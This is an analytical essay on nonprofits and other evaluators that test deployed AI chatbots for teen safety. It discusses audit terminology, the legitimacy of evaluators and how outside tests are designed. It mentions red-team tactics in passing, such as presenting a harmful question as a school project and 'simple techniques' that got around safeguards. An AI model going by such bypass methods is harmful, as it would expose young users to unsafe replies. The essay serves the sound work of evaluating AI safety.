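# Civil Society Organizations as Evaluators of Deployed AI: Sources of Legitimacy and Capacity

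## Who tests AI products already in use

Civil society organizations, which are non-governmental nonprofits with a public purpose, test AI products that millions of people already use. In October 2026, the American nonprofit Common Sense Media published a rating of OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Its testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, had sent the chatbot more than 4,000 prompts. The institute's report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for all children under 18.

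OpenAI had no say over that verdict and disputed the testing behind it. Universities, government institutes and commercial firms publish similar judgments, with different skills, budgets and access. A parent, a lawmaker or the developer may have reason to act on a judgment, depending on who made it and how, but there are no settled terms for describing the evaluators or their methods.

### Evaluation, audit, red-teaming and assurance

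Evaluation is the broadest term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes closer outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, applies it to any activity that measures or describes the properties of an AI system or of the organization operating it. An audit is narrower, because the auditor compares a system or a company's practice with a stated standard and judges whether it meets that standard. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adds that an audit may leave out the wider consequences of using the product, since the auditor's task is to make this comparison.

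Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said that the company recruits outside red-teamers to discover new risks, and that their work leads to new evaluations. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* uses "assurance" to mean ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate" how trustworthy an AI system is.

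If a chatbot's maker promises that it will refer suicidal users to a crisis line, an evaluator could send it 500 messages that call for a referral and report that it gave one 400 times, or 80 percent of the time. That figure becomes an audit finding once the evaluator compares it with a threshold, say 95 percent, and declares that the product fails. A red-teamer would try to cause failures directly, perhaps by presenting the question as part of a school project. One success proves that the failure can happen, but not how often ordinary users encounter it. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behavior testers find is only a lower bound on the harm a system could do. Assurance would combine repeated tests, a check on how the company handles the failures, and a statement that customers can rely on.

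In practice, people use terms like "audit" and "evaluation" more loosely. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) notes that under the standards of ISO, the international standards body, people audit processes and evaluate products. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) chooses "assurance" over "audit" to suggest continuing and perhaps voluntary improvement, because "audit" brings to mind an inspection after something has gone wrong.

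Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute calls its evaluations "risk assessments", but they have most of the features of an audit. *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes eight published principles, a minimum score of 95 percent for detecting clear disclosures of a crisis, and a verdict on a five-level scale. Raji and colleagues observed in 2022 that people did not conventionally count tests by nonprofits, journalists and academics as audits, even though such tests had exposed serious weaknesses in AI systems.

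Calling an evaluation an "audit" matters because financial auditors can face liability for false assurance. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, records one commenter's view that AI audits should for that reason stay close to yes-or-no questions. "Does the company do what it claims?" fits that format fairly well, but the question advocacy groups most want to answer, "Is this chatbot safe for a 13-year-old?", does not.

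### First, second and third parties

Testers can also be classified by their relation to the company. As *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) defines the terms, a company's own staff carry out first-party audits, contractors carry out second-party audits, and people with no contractual tie to the company carry out third-party audits.

First-party testers have the closest view of the system and can get problems fixed, but the public seldom sees their results. In one well-known exception, news came out in 2018 that Amazon had dropped a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Third-party testers have less access but more freedom. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a work on reporting flaws in AI systems, lists their advantages as a wider range of expertise, quick responses to new problems and no conflicts of interest, though the last does not always hold. Common Sense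 Media, for example, takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it rates, according to *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story on the ABC News site.

The labels for auditors are most confusing when a company hires an outsider. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts consulting firms that sell "audits-as-a-service" as second parties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a hired outsider an "external" auditor and reserves "third-party" for regulators, journalists, nonprofits and others whom the company has not hired. Under the convention Raji and colleagues describe, an outsider the company engages can still be a third party. Their example is the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. In *Pragmatic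 auditing*, a second party may be a customer or another team in the same company.

Companies can benefit from the ambiguity of the term "third-party audit". Pymetrics, a firm that screens job candidates, hired two researchers, Wilson and Mislove, to examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data. Pymetrics then marketed the published study as a third-party audit, although it had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors. Many researchers objected in an open letter. HireVue, another screening firm, drew criticism for misrepresenting an audit by the consultancy ORCAA and for putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Under the stricter definition, which reserves "third-party" for testers who neither build the system nor work for its builder, both were second-party audits, regardless of the quality of the testing.

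### What changes when the product is in use

Much of the technical work on AI testing concerns models, the trained programs that produce text or images. But people use products, which include much more than the model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports the criticism that emerging evaluation standards mostly address model behavior and leave out the system as a whole.

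OpenAI built ChatGPT for Teens from settings, prompts, interface features and classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), which it switches on for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. Someone who tested only the underlying model would miss all of these layers. A test limited to accounts already in teen mode would not show whether OpenAI places teenagers' accounts in that mode. OpenAI estimates a user's age from signals such as activity times and conversation topics, but test accounts that the institute had registered as adults never moved into teen mode, even after the testers wrote that they were 13.

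Users also change the product by how they use it. A parent can schedule hours when ChatGPT is supposed to tutor a teenager through homework instead of giving answers, but the teenager can leave that mode by deleting a short prefix from the message. Examining the model's properties would not reveal this, so testers need to use the product as a teenager trying to avoid homework would.

Updates also complicate testing. The institute tested in July and again in September, and acknowledged that it could not separate the effect of the new teen mode from that of any change in the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues list related problems, including developers who switch to a weaker version of a model at busy times without telling anyone. They warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A finding about a deployed product therefore needs a date, an account type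 and a list of settings before anyone can repeat it or fairly dispute it.

Testing before release has advantages that later testing lacks. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then addressed before launch. Pre-release testers sometimes receive versions of a model with fewer safeguards, which show what the model could do if its filters failed. Companies may also keep some dangerous systems for internal use and never release them. But no one can fully answer the NTIA's question of whether a system is fit for purpose in its "actual deployment context" until the system is deployed.

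### Four kinds of evaluator

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) puts academic groups, independent labs and third-party auditors in a single category, "evaluation providers". Its other five types of actor are developers, consumers, regulators, funders and the media. This category is convenient for tracing how test scores circulate, but too broad for examining whom a tester answers to. For that purpose, testers are usually divided into advocacy groups, academic labs, government institutes and commercial auditors.

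| Kind | Current example | Usual client | Usual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy group | Common Sense Media, through its Youth AI Safety Institute | None; it addresses families, schools and lawmakers | Public ratings, often with demands on the company |
| Academic lab | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, home of the HELM benchmark | None as a rule; it addresses other researchers | Papers, benchmarks and public score tables |
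| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | Its own government | Technical reports, and findings for developers |
| Commercial auditor | Irregular, a security firm that tested the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5 | The company under test | A report to the client, sometimes with a public version |

Journalists don't fit any row of the table, but they produced one of the most cited third-party audits. In 2016, the newsroom ProPublica examined a score that American courts used to predict reoffending and showed that it wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than it did white defendants.

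The rows also overlap. Common Sense Media's website asks visitors to lobby their governors over AI laws, which is ordinary advocacy. In May 2026 the same organization launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, which it described as an independent research and testing organization (Common Sense Media, 2026). Reporters use different terms for this combination. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), an Axios article, has "advocacy group" in its headline and "third-party testing" in its page title, while the Associated Press used "watchdog group". The organization's relationship with OpenAI also varies, since the company it judged so harshly in October was its partner in January 2026 on a measure to protect young users.

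Advocacy groups also draw on expertise from universities. For *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media's researchers worked with psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab and held more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps, covering 13 conditions. A reader who trusts only the advocacy group or only the academic lab would have to decide which of them shaped the verdict.

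Evaluation nonprofits also blur the division. METR, which mainly does technical testing of AI models, is legally a civil society organization, but it does some of its work inside AI companies, with their consent and with access to material that outsiders never see. In that respect it is more like a commercial auditor than like Common Sense Media. Raji and colleagues sensibly respond to this kind of ambiguity by looking past the label to the arrangements of each audit, such as who chose the auditor, who paid, what the auditor could see and who controls publication.

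### How many there are, and what they cover

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, published in 2022, was the first broad count of people working in algorithmic auditing. Its researchers listed 438 individuals at 189 organizations who conducted algorithmic audits or did directly relevant work, interviewed 10 leading figures and received 152 survey replies. Many more respondents studied or argued about audits than performed them. Only 56, or 37 percent, had ever taken part in an audit. Respondents could claim several roles, and 96 identified as researchers, 65 as advocates, 12 as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party auditors and 11 as third-party auditors. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the researchers cautioned that the respondents may not represent auditors as a whole.

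For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared after release, of which 211 came entirely from third parties. They scored the material on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation of the topic, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context. Two annotators independently scored a subset of 390 items as a check. The team also interviewed 10 people from for-profit and non-profit developers.

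Developers' reports averaged 0.77 for level of detail, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The difference held for all seven topics in a statistical model that controlled for the developer, its country and the year. Depending on the topic, the odds of reaching a higher level of detail were about 9 to 106 times lower for a developer's report than for a third-party evaluation (log-odds ratios of −2.22 to −4.66). Developers' reporting on environmental costs also fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023, and Meta, which had reported in detail on bias in its early models, mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release. One interviewee from a for-profit developer said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing.

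Some of the gap between 0.77 and 2.64 probably comes from how the team gathered its material. It searched for outside evaluations of each topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers, so a paper that reported nothing on a topic was unlikely to be counted under it, while a developer that reported nothing scored zero. The scores also measure how fully a source reports its evaluation, and a fully reported test can still be a bad one. The decline within single companies is harder to explain away, because it is measured by comparing a developer's newer reports with its own older ones.

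Outsiders could not fill every gap in developers' reporting. Only 8 percent of developers' reports covered the labor of data workers and moderators, and third parties had also published almost nothing on it, because the information is in company records. The same is true of much of what a model costs to train and run. Where outsiders could work freely, they concentrated on the best-known models, chiefly American and then Chinese, and left less popular ones largely unexamined.

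Reuel and colleagues examined foundation models apart from any particular application. They left out cooperative evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and the specialist evaluators METR and Apollo Research because those dealt with other risks, such as biological weapons. Their sample would also exclude a consumer rating like the one of ChatGPT for Teens, because it tests a product and was not peer reviewed. The best recent count of outside evaluation therefore leaves out the work that advocacy groups mostly do. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a review from November 2026, describes the field as still fragmented and concentrated in well-resourced places, with few evaluators from the Global South.

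## What makes an evaluator legitimate

Civil society groups that rate AI products usually appoint themselves, without an election or legal mandate, and the company that built the product seldom has a say. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) nonetheless credits such groups with "the legitimacy and credibility" to bring others together around shared standards and to monitor both industry and government. The paper also raises the concern that funding cuts and unfilled seats on decision-making bodies may have left civil society without the expertise to do this. A group can have legitimacy, credibility or expertise without having the other two.

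### Legitimacy, credibility, authority and capacity

An evaluator is legitimate if others have good reason to accept its right to make and publish a judgment. A finding is credible if its audience has reason to believe it. Authority is the recognized power to make people act on a judgment even if they disagree with it, as when a regulator orders a product off the market. Capacity is the ability to design, run, interpret and repeat a test.

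Suppose a school district draws 20 parents and teenagers by lot and asks them to advise it on chatbots. On its first day, the panel has legitimacy but no findings, testers or power over any company. Now suppose a hobbyist posts a link to a conversation in which a chatbot gives dangerous advice. The finding is credible because the conversation is stored on the chatbot company's own website, but the hobbyist cannot test the product systematically or make the company do anything, and has no special claim to judge whether the product is safe overall.

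An evaluator can also have authority without capacity, credibility or acceptance. A dictator could give a nephew the legal power to ban chatbots, even if the nephew had never run a test and nobody had reason to believe his findings or accept him as a judge. Capacity alone is probably more common. A chatbot maker might test a competitor's product with great skill, but readers would have good reason to doubt whatever it published.

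*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* shows that control over the test itself can also be split. In 2025, the international network of government AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, and received credit as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. The paper separates design authority (control over what to test and how) from infrastructure authority (control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test needs). In the twelve African evaluation projects it examined, evaluators with only design authority achieved partial independence at most.

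### Being accepted and deserving acceptance

Sociologists usually treat legitimacy as a matter of perception. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) defines it as a "generalized perception or assumption" that an organization's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the standards of some social system. It distinguishes pragmatic legitimacy, which rests on the audience's self-interest, from moral legitimacy, which rests on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy, which rests on familiarity. A parent might accept a nonprofit's chatbot rating because it is useful, because protecting children is right, or because the parent takes it for granted that nonprofits issue ratings.

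*Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote, sorts organizations into four states: "accepted" (people take them for granted), "proper" (they have passed a deliberate examination), "debated" and "illegitimate". The state depends on the audience, so an old food company can be accepted by its customers and proper in the eyes of state inspectors. The review also repeats an older distinction between performance challenges, which allege that an organization does its job badly, and value challenges, which allege that the job is not worth doing. OpenAI made a performance challenge when it disputed the testing behind the rating of ChatGPT for Teens. A company that objected to any advocacy group rating its products would be making a value challenge, which better testing would not answer.

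*Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler et al., 2026) traces people's perceptions of legitimacy to both individual and collective judgments. Someone may therefore accept a group partly because others do, which is a poor reason to think the group deserves acceptance. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes sociological legitimacy, which an institution has when people widely believe it has the right to rule, from normative legitimacy, which it has when it really does have that right.

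Theories of normative legitimacy mostly concern governments. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, asked what could create a moral duty to obey collective decisions that go against one's own preferences. His answer was input legitimacy, which comes from decisions that express what the people want, and output legitimacy, which comes from decisions that serve their common interest by solving problems they could not solve alone. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput", meaning the openness and accountability of the process between input and output. These ideas apply fairly easily to evaluators. One can ask whether the people concerned had a say in what a group tests, whether its findings help them, and whether outsiders can follow how it got from its prompts to its verdict.

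Nobody has a duty to obey a chatbot rating, so an evaluator should not have to meet the standard of legitimacy for a state. In *Institutional Legitimacy*, Adams proposes a much weaker notion, on which a legitimate institution has only the right to function without coercive interference. The standards it must meet to earn that right depend on what it does. For example, Adams holds the Loyal Order of the Moose, an American social club, to far lower standards than a state. On this view, an advocacy group needs no mandate to test a chatbot and publish the result, provided it does not violate anyone's rights in doing so.

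Adams's standard explains why no one may shut the group down, but not why anyone should heed its rating. Buchanan and Keohane's criteria for bodies such as the World Trade Organization are more useful for that. An institution should not persist in serious injustice, should provide benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative, and should follow its stated procedures and goals. Its claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them. An evaluator would meet them if its tests did not endanger people, it told the public something that no one else was telling it equally well, and it followed its own published method.

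An evaluator can be legitimate without being right every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* attributes to the philosopher John Rawls the view that institutions can be unjust and still legitimate, because legitimacy is a less demanding standard than justice. Similarly, one mistaken rating is a reason to correct the rating, but not to disregard the organization that issued it.

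### The argument for civil society evaluators

The case for giving these groups a role in judging AI products can be set out in five steps:

1. Developers have an interest in the results of tests on their own products.
2. Someone outside the developer must therefore test those products too.
3. Choosing which harms to test for, and what failure rate to tolerate, is a value judgment.
4. People exposed to the harm have a claim on that judgment.
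5. Bodies answerable to those people therefore have standing to make it.

A developer generally wants to find a dangerous fault before its customers or a court does, and Amazon's internal review did catch a hiring algorithm that discriminated against women. Developers have much less reason to publish what they find. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that companies avoided looking bad on environmental costs by reporting nothing. A developer's interest is therefore a better reason to doubt its public reports than to doubt its knowledge of its own product. Advocacy groups have interests too, since an alarming rating can bring attention and donations. This is a reason to have several testers rather than rely on either a developer or an advocacy group alone.

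Buchanan and Keohane argue that outside groups, including NGOs, should check what an institution reports about itself. They support this with an analogy from economics. If the seller of a used car will not let a competent mechanic examine it, the buyer can reasonably infer that something is wrong. They also see an advantage in having many outside groups. Each group has only some of the information, but the institution cannot predict when someone will combine it, so it has a reason to behave well all the time.

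Outside monitoring can also benefit the party being monitored. *NGO Monitoring and the Legitimacy of International Cooperation* (2012) uses a formal model to explain why governments invite NGOs to monitor their agreements. The invitation gives the public credible evidence of success because the NGO would expose a failure. By the same logic, a developer that invites outside testers gains credibility only if they are free to publish bad results. All of this applies equally to a university, a government institute or a commercial auditor, as long as it is competent and independent of the developer.

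The reason to involve civil society in particular has to be that testing involves value judgments. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) adopts a definition of risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, consequences for "something that humans value". Under that definition, nobody can measure a risk without first deciding what matters. *AI Mismatches* (2025), which presents a method for identifying harmful AI products before they are built, likewise makes the tolerable error rate depend on how severe the errors are and what users expect. It cites drivers who followed faulty GPS directions off a collapsed bridge, and observes that such rare cases do not usually reduce the technology's overall value. This reasonable view is itself a judgment about how to weigh a few deaths against a great deal of convenience.

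The Youth AI Safety Institute's requirement that a chatbot detect at least 95 percent of clear disclosures of a crisis involves a similar judgment. If 10,000 teenagers make such a disclosure, a chatbot can miss 500 and still pass. Suppose a stricter setting would miss only 100, but would wrongly flag 3 percent of ordinary conversations instead of 1 percent. Over a million ordinary conversations, it would raise 20,000 more false alarms, or 50 for each of the 400 additional teenagers it noticed. If a false alarm only displays a helpline number, most parents would probably accept the trade. If it sends a message to the teenager's parents or the police, the answer is much less clear. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, a problem philosophers of science call inductive risk.

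The threshold still depends in large part on facts. A parents' group that asked psychiatrists how many of the 400 would otherwise come to harm would set a better threshold than one that guessed. Evaluators also rely less on value judgments when a developer has made a specific promise, because they can measure performance against the developer's own number. They rely on them most for open-ended verdicts such as "unsafe for under-18s".

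People exposed to a harm may have a claim to a say in where the threshold for it is set. Scharpf describes a similar problem between countries. When Germany's central bank set interest rates, it could raise unemployment in France, where no one had authorized it to make that choice. A chatbot company that decides how many missed disclosures are acceptable also imposes the consequences on people who had no part in the decision. Those who judge a system can also be far from the people it affects. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that the main private organizations auditing the most advanced AI were all in the United States or the United Kingdom, while users of these systems live all over the world.

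Still, a claim to be heard is weaker than a claim to decide, and the people exposed to a product want different things. A teenager who relies on a chatbot for help with schoolwork, or who has no one else to talk to, could be harmed by losing it and has as good a claim to be heard as one whom the chatbot has endangered. The premise therefore supports consulting affected people on both sides of the threshold, not only those with complaints.

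Buchanan and Keohane break accountability into standards, information that lets people apply the standards, and the ability to penalize those who fail to meet them. They add that it must be accountability to the right people. The World Bank was highly accountable to its largest donor countries, but this did not ensure that it considered the interests of the people its rules affected. An advocacy group that publishes its principles and methods supplies standards and information, but penalizing it is harder. A dissatisfied parent can stop reading or donating, but cannot remove anyone unless the group has voting members. It is also unclear whether such a group can claim to represent a constituency at all.

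A government institute answers to ministers whom voters can remove, so in a working democracy its standing under this argument is at least as good as a civil society group's. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* treats the question of whom evaluations should serve as a research question, even for bodies that a state would license to check AI systems. Under this argument, civil society groups have standing to judge alongside others, in proportion to how answerable they actually are, but they have no power to punish. Buchanan and Keohane suggest a sensible division of labor, in which many civil society groups monitor and legislatures impose penalties.

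### Whether it is enough to be right

One objection is that an evaluator needs only to be right and to produce repeatable data, since nobody then has to decide whom to trust. Whether a chatbot failed 100 times out of 500 does not depend on who counted. ProPublica had no mandate from defendants when it examined the scores that courts used to predict reoffending, and a mandate would not have made its figures more accurate. Asking about an evaluator's standing may even do harm, because it lets a company attack the evaluator when it cannot fault the findings.

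For individual findings, this view is correct. A developer that can reproduce a failure should fix it, even if the report came from a competitor or a crank. But repeatability does not show what was worth testing. Suppose one group sends a chatbot 500 messages from teenagers in crisis and finds that it mishandles 100. Another sends 500 homework questions about the suicides in *Romeo and Juliet* and finds that it answers all but five helpfully. The first group calls the chatbot dangerous, and the second calls it a good tutor. Both results are repeatable, but rerunning the tests will not show which one should decide whether a school buys the chatbot.

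Groups that issue ratings should publish the numbers behind them. Leaving the verdicts to readers would also help, but readers could only apply their own thresholds to tests that someone else chose to run. Someone also has to choose the metrics and scoring rules, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* groups under "framework authority", the power to set the rules of an evaluation, including what counts as harm. The Kenyan researchers contributed tasks and translations, which the paper would class as "content authority", a lesser power to supply tasks, data or languages within a framework that others have set. The figures from such an exercise could all be accurate and still leave out the harms that matter most to Kenyans.

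### What makes an NGO's claims believable

Most parents will never rerun a test, so they have to decide whether to believe the group that ran it. *The Credibility of Transnational NGOs*, a book edited by the political scientists Peter Gourevitch, David Lake and Janice Gross Stein, examines groups in a similar position, such as those that certify elections as fair or products as ethically made. Its opening chapter, *Beyond virtue* (2012), points out that the public is usually far from the scene and relies largely on the NGOs' own reports. Good intentions are not enough to make those reports believable, partly because many NGOs have grown from small activist groups into large organizations with the usual bureaucratic faults. The book's research points to four things that help: interests shared with the audience, effort that requires sacrifice, penalties for falsehood and outside checks.

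Shared interests are the easiest source of legitimacy to claim. Parents believe a child safety group because it seems to want what they want. But a group can share its audience's mistakes as well as its interests, and people seldom scrutinize a finding that confirms their fears.

Substantial effort shows that a group is serious. *Credibility and compromises* (2012), the book's concluding chapter, describes how Rugmark, which certifies rugs made without child labor, built schools because the public could not easily observe its main work. The schools were good evidence of commitment to children, but not that any particular rug was made without child labor. The effort behind the rating of ChatGPT for Teens, which used more than 4,000 prompts, bears more directly on the result because a larger sample narrows the margin of error. But if the prompts were badly chosen, their number would mainly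 show that the testers had worked hard.

Penalties for falsehood often come from a group's peers. Kiva, which lets people make small loans through its website, was heavily criticized for oversimplifying how the lending worked. *Beyond virtue* notes that the critics were friendly and feared the misrepresentation would also damage other microfinance organizations. AI evaluators have only recently begun to form a community that could police its members this way. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluation organizations set up the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to coordinate on shared standards.

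Outside checks matter most when an audience has become suspicious. After September 2001, Western governments worried that Islamic Relief might be channeling money to terrorists, and the charity reformed itself to show that it followed the same practices as similar NGOs. The source of a monitor's funding can also arouse suspicion. *Credibility and compromises* reports that monitors sponsored or controlled by manufacturers had difficulty winning consumers' support, as Kaleen did in the rug trade.

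The same chapter observes that election monitors from authoritarian countries who certify every election, however corrupt, have little influence on people who want to promote democracy. A verdict that is the same in every case provides no evidence about any particular one, so there is equal reason to ignore a group that condemns everything. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a chatbot is dangerous, and a group fails every dangerous chatbot but also 90 percent of safe ones. A failing grade raises the probability of danger only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or about 53 percent, so the parent has learned almost nothing. If the group failed only 10 percent of safe chatbots, the same grade would raise the probability to about 91 percent. An advocacy group that wants people to heed its warnings should therefore be willing to pass a product, and should publish its passes as prominently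 as its failures.

### An anonymous tester and a trusted group

Suppose an anonymous tester posts 500 prompts, along with the date, account type and settings, and reports that a chatbot gave dangerous answers to 100 of them. Several people rerun the test and get the same result. The tester has shown capacity, and the finding is credible even though no one knows who the tester is. The developer has enough information to start fixing the problem.

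Now suppose the tester originally wrote 5,000 prompts, of which the same 100 produced dangerous answers, and posted only 500, including all the failures. Everyone who reruns the posted test will get a failure rate of 20 percent, but the rate for the full set was 2 percent. Reruns confirm the 100 failures but don't reveal how the tester chose the prompts. People could ask a named organization how it chose them, and the organization would have something to lose if it lied. So if the anonymous post concludes that the chatbot is "unsafe for children", readers should believe in the 100 failures but give the conclusion no more weight than any stranger's opinion. They also can't count on the tester to test the chatbot again after its next update.

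Suppose a children's charity with millions of supporters rates a chatbot as dangerous, and nobody can repeat the test. How much this counts against the charity depends on the reason. If the developer has since replaced the model, the charity is not at fault, and its records may still let others check how it reached the result. If the test used real teenagers' conversations, privacy is a good reason to withhold them. The charity might also keep its prompts secret so that the developer cannot tune the chatbot to pass. In each case, a school that has to choose a product next week could reasonably rely on the charity's past accuracy, especially if another chatbot would work as well. The developer is worse off, because it has to respond to the rating without being able to examine the failures behind it.

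The charity could solve most of this by letting another evaluator inspect the prompts and transcripts in confidence. If it persistently refused, its refusal would create a presumption that it is illegitimate under the test that Buchanan and Keohane apply to global institutions, because it would be keeping outsiders from getting the information they need to assess it. Parents might keep trusting the charity for years, but they would have much less reason to.

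## What a valid test from outside the company requires

An outside tester can usually only send a chatbot messages and read its replies, as any customer can. With this black-box access, the tester cannot see the hidden instructions that shape a conversation, the classifiers that screen it, or the company's records of how people use the product. The value of the test therefore depends on which accounts, messages, grading rules and comparisons the tester chooses.

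Two nonprofits published tests of ChatGPT's protections for young users in autumn 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute released its assessment of ChatGPT for Teens on October 7, with a fairly full account of its method. In November, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online hate and disinformation, released *Safety Not Found*. *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that researchers found 41 percent of ChatGPT's answers to simulated children harmful, and 82 percent when they used simple techniques to get around the safeguards. The article misnames the group as the "Center for Countering Digital Harm".

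### Stating the claim under test

A tester first needs a claim that the results could prove false. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI's launch announcement of August 18, contains a fairly precise one. It states that users go into the teen mode automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18. Anyone can check this by opening accounts. The announcement also promises "stronger built-in safety protections", which means little until the tester decides what to compare them with. The institute compared the teen mode with the version of ChatGPT that teenagers had a few weeks earlier, and asked what the new tools and settings had changed for them.

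Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organization, published its questions in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* before it had tested the new mode. Publishing questions early makes it harder to drop the ones on which the product does well. A tester can also borrow a standard from lawmakers. In the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), researchers at McGill University tested four consumer chatbots against the categories of harm in a Canadian bill on social media safety.

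If the two sides have different claims in mind, more data will not settle their dispute. The institute counted it as a failure that teenagers can leave Study mode during hours their parents have set for it. OpenAI told Fried that it had deliberately allowed this after consulting education experts and teenagers. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI's help center accurately describes the feature as choosing when new chats start in Study mode. The test therefore did not show that OpenAI broke that promise, but it did show that the feature does less than many parents would expect, since ChatGPT completed every assignment once the testers had left Study mode.

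### Personas and accounts

Testers who pose as teenagers usually write personas, which are invented users with an age, a history and a way of talking. The Youth AI Safety Institute wrote four for its test of parental alerts. One was a 14-year-old whose mother had died and who lived with an abusive father, and another was a 17-year-old who had already had residential treatment for an eating disorder. Each came with opening messages and instructions for how the conversation should deepen. These details keep testers consistent and give the chatbot the kind of context a real conversation would contain.

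An adult who plays a teenager in crisis may still be more explicit or more persistent than a real teenager. Torney, who heads the institute's AI assessments, acknowledges that "a researcher operating a test account still isn't a teen" and, in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, treats this as an unsolved problem for the whole field. The institute uses examples of real conversations between children to plan its tests, which should help with the wording, but nobody has shown that its personas get the same replies as the teenagers they represent.

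The choice of account matters as much as the choice of character. Many evaluators send prompts through an API, a connection that lets software reach the model directly. Torney points out that this is cheap and easy to do at scale but often misses the layers that turn a model into a product. The institute's staff instead typed into ordinary ChatGPT accounts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), the group's earlier report on ChatGPT, combined the two approaches. According to CommBox's summary, *Fake friend*, researchers recorded conversations on accounts they had created for three 13-year-old personas, then sent prompts to the API many times. The most quoted figure, that 53 percent of answers were harmful, came from the API, so it describes the model rather than the product teenagers use, which the recorded conversations tested.

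Even a real account can have an unrealistic history. Before the launch, the institute sent 990 prompts about 13 clinical conditions from one account registered to a 13-year-old, and it normally left ChatGPT's memory feature on. Few teenagers have depression, mania, psychosis and an eating disorder within a few weeks. If ChatGPT drew on earlier conversations, some of its replies were shaped by a history that a real user would be unlikely to have. Using a new account for each condition would avoid this but take much more work.

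A test can also be too short. The institute's adult-registered accounts never moved into the teen mode, but the test lasted only seven days and about 1,000 prompts. OpenAI told Fried that its age estimation can take up to two weeks. The test therefore shows that a child who has said "I'm 13" can spend a week without the full protections, but not that the system fails after two weeks. OpenAI says that it applies some weaker protections in the meantime, but the institute saw no change.

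### Prompts and repetition

The institute wrote 390 different prompts on mental health. Before anyone saw a reply, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. Deciding this in advance stops testers from adjusting the standard to fit the answers. The other 189 prompts helped testers detect unnecessary referrals, because a chatbot that added a hotline number to every reply would get a perfect score on the 201. None of the 30 prompts about ADHD called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one in response to 27 of them. The institute warns that teenagers who keep seeing unnecessary referrals may stop reading them.

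A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers often repeat prompts. Education Week (2025) reports that researchers for *Fake Friend* used 20 prompts for each case study and collected 1,200 responses, 638 of them harmful. With three personas, that is an average of 20 responses per prompt. Newsroom America's account of *Safety Not Found* doesn't include the number of prompts, the grading method or a reply from OpenAI. Suppose, for illustration, that the group again sent 60 prompts 20 times each and judged 41 percent of the 1,200 responses harmful.

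If all 1,200 answers were independent, the 95 percent margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 / 1,200) ≈ 0.028,

or about 3 percentage points either way. But 20 answers to one prompt are likely to resemble each other. If a chatbot mishandles a question once, it will probably mishandle it again. Statisticians express this as a correlation, which is 0 if repeating a prompt is as informative as writing a new one, and 1 if every prompt always gets the same verdict. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,200 answers carry as much information as

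1,200 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 114

independent answers. The margin grows to about 9 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 50 percent.

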